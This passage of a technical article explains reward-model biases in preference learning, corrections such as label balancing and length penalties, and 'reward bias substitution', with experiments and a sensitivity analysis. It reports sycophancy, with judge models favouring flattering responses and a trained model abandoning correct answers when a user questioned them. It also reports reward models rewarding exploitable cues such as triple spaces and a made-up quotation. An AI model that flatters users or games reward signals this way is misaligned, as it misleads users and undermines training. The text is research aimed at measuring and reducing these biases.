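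They also class *model-style bias* as resistant. Reward models tend to score text higher or lower when it is more typical of a particular language model than of others. The correlations average only about 0.1 but reach 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. Few developers would think to include this cue in their weights.

### Five cues and a fix that overshot on agreement

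Bharadwaj and colleagues used the counterfactual pairs described in the opening section to compare reward models with people on five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers counted how often a reward model disagreed with the majority.

The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. They disagreed with people least often about lists, about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. They disagreed more than 50% of the time about jargon and vagueness, which people disliked much more than the models did.

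For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

The researchers fixed this by adding new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response showed the cue and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it. They kept the original chosen response as the preferred one, mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, and trained the reward models further. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

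For sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. In the new pairs for this cue, the agreeing response is always rejected, whatever the user said. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the reward models had already favoured flattery slightly less than people did. It could also be due to chance, as it amounts to only about four pairs in 100. The prompts expressed opinions such as the one about modern art, so the test can't show whether the corrected models contradict users who are right.

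### Reward bias substitution

Correcting one cue can also change others. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and describe it as optimisation pressure moving from the corrected cue to a correlated one. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose a reward model's score is

r = a · length + b · confidence + w · quality,

where each feature has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one among the starting language model's responses. If the features follow bell-shaped distributions, reinforcement learning shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Deleting the length term therefore changes the results by

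- −ρ · a/β for average confidence, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence, and
- −s · a/β for average quality, where s is the correlation between length and quality.

Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure, so ρ may well be negative. With a = β = 0.1, ρ = −0.3 and s = 0.2, deleting the length bonus raises average confidence by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers average quality by 0.2. Confidence rises even though its bonus, b, hasn't changed, because the length bonus had been encouraging long, hedged answers.

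In this model, substitution occurs only if the cues are correlated in the language model's responses. If ρ is zero, removing the length bonus does not change confidence. Removing it lowers quality only if length and quality are positively correlated. The same formulas apply to label balancing on length when it amounts to subtracting a fixed length bonus.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to true quality and to the other unwanted cues.

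| True quality | Other cues unchanged | Another cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column includes improvements. If long responses also contain more lists, removing the length bonus will reduce both. Many developers would welcome this, but the drop in lists still counts as a change in another cue.

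No benchmark based on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it includes the true quality of every response. The correlations ρ and s depend on the language model that developers then train. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the benchmark the same, and produces all four outcomes by changing only the starting language model.

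Developers therefore have to optimise a language model against the original reward model and again against the corrected one, then measure quality and the other cues in the responses. If the benchmark responses come from the starting language model, developers can estimate these results without training by weighting each response by exp(r/β), normalised within each prompt. These weights become unreliable when training would favour responses that the starting model rarely writes, which is another problem of overlap.

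Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish success in this sense. Twelve showed better results after optimisation but lacked adequate measurements of the other cues. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when the team retested the methods.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

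In the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They used the Llama-based Skywork-V2 reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its score per 100 tokens. The table gives averages over four runs per setting. TriviaQA asks for free-form answers to trivia questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. The last column shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it.

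| Penalty | Mean length (tokens) | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% | 58% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% | 60% |

With the strongest penalty, the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused these effects. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

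Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from the lost accuracy. Accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% at the strongest penalty. The researchers didn't match the penalties to a measured length bias, so the strongest may have been too large. They also didn't test whether the reward model's scores had come to depend more on confidence. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do damage that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect, but it is weaker evidence that pressure moved from length to confidence.

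Another experiment tested two published length corrections on five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 responses. Huang and colleagues' correction uses a curve from length to score, and Fein and colleagues' uses a projection. The first three numeric columns give the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt. The last two give length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected reward model's choices.

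| Reward model | Original | Curve | Projection | Win rate, curve | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

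Across all prompts pooled together, the curve reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, where best-of-n selection takes place, it often reversed the bias and sometimes strengthened it. This supports the earlier suggestion that the curve overshoots because it pools responses to different prompts. Weights on preference pairs avoid this error because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

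The comparison may favour the projection, because three of its designers worked on this study and the team didn't tune the strength of the curve. Nobody measured other cues, so the results show that corrections failed but not that another bias took over.

Length and sycophancy can also be linked, though the evidence is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty might favour endorsement. However, when the models gave a separate one-word verdict on each poster, the verdict was not reliably linked to the length of their full response.

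### Does balancing many cues at once help?

Balancing several cues together can prevent some errors. Suppose chosen responses exceed rejected ones by an average of 0.4 in both length and confidence, with each difference scaled so that its square averages 1. Suppose also that the two differences have a correlation of 0.5. The approximate formula from the section on new comparison pairs then gives each cue a weight of 0.27, leaving out the constant factor.

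| Correction | Weight on length | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Train without access to length | 0 | 0.40 |
| Label balancing on length | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Label balancing on both | 0 | 0 |

A reward model that can't use length relies more on confidence, because confidence also becomes a proxy for length. Label balancing on length avoids this but penalises length too heavily, since part of length's association with the label came from confidence. Balancing both cues works here, but only because the example leaves out quality. If better responses also tended to be longer and more confident, balancing both cues would make their weights negative, just as balancing length alone made length's weight negative.

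Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models on new pairs for several cues at once. They report consistent improvements for length, jargon and vagueness, with no loss of overall quality.

In the linear model of substitution, only quality would drive training if developers removed the bonus for every unwanted cue, but nobody has a complete list of these cues. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit that tested 17 candidate properties on the reward model from their GRPO experiment. Ten of them raised the reward model's scores even though a language-model judge rated them unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers who correct several cues claim only that they found no substitution among the cues they measured.

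A longer list also has a drawback for input weights, because each added covariate can reduce overlap. To address sycophancy, the list needs to include correctness as well as agreement.

### Sensitivity analysis

Developers can't balance a difference they haven't measured, but they can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusions.

Return to the original 1,000 preference pairs, in which the longer response won 78.5% of the time, and suppose the developer has measured no covariates. With the order shuffled, the estimated odds that the first response is the longer one are 1 to 1 in every pair. Now suppose that some unmeasured difference, such as accuracy, makes the true odds up to Λ times higher or lower. The correct inverse weight is

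1/e = 1 + (1 − e)/e,

so it lies somewhere between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ. These limits differ by a factor of Λ. The longer response's weighted win rate is lowest when every pair it lost counts Λ times as much as every pair it won:

lowest win rate = 0.785 / (0.785 + 0.215 · Λ).

Reversing the weights gives the highest.

| Λ | Lowest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 1.5 | 70.9% | 84.6% |
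| 2 | 64.6% | 88.0% |
| 3.65 | 50.0% | 93.0% |

An unmeasured difference could account for the whole advantage of longer responses only if Λ were at least 3.65. Label balancing weighted the pairs that the longer response lost 3.65 times as heavily as those it won, so it in effect assumes the worst case, in which length has no effect on the annotators.

To judge which values of Λ are plausible, the developer could have experts check a random sample of 200 pairs. If the longer response is better in 140 of them, the odds are 2.3 to 1, with a 95% range of about 1.8 to 3.2. In that case, accuracy alone can't explain the full advantage. The developer can also leave out any measured covariates one at a time and see how much the estimated odds change. An unmeasured difference could be much stronger than any measured one, but assuming so needs some justification.

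The developer could then train reward models with the worst-case weights at several plausible values of Λ and check whether the models still favour longer responses. This would show how much the conclusion depends on unmeasured differences, including ones nobody has thought of, but it wouldn't identify those differences or show which reward model is correct.

In the example at the start of this section, the agreeing response won 70.4% of the time. An unmeasured difference could explain that win rate entirely if Λ were at least 2.4. Users were right in 80% of those pairs, so the odds that the agreeing response was the correct one were 4 to 1, well above 2.4. A developer who hadn't recorded whether users were right therefore couldn't conclude from the win rate that the annotators were rewarding agreement.
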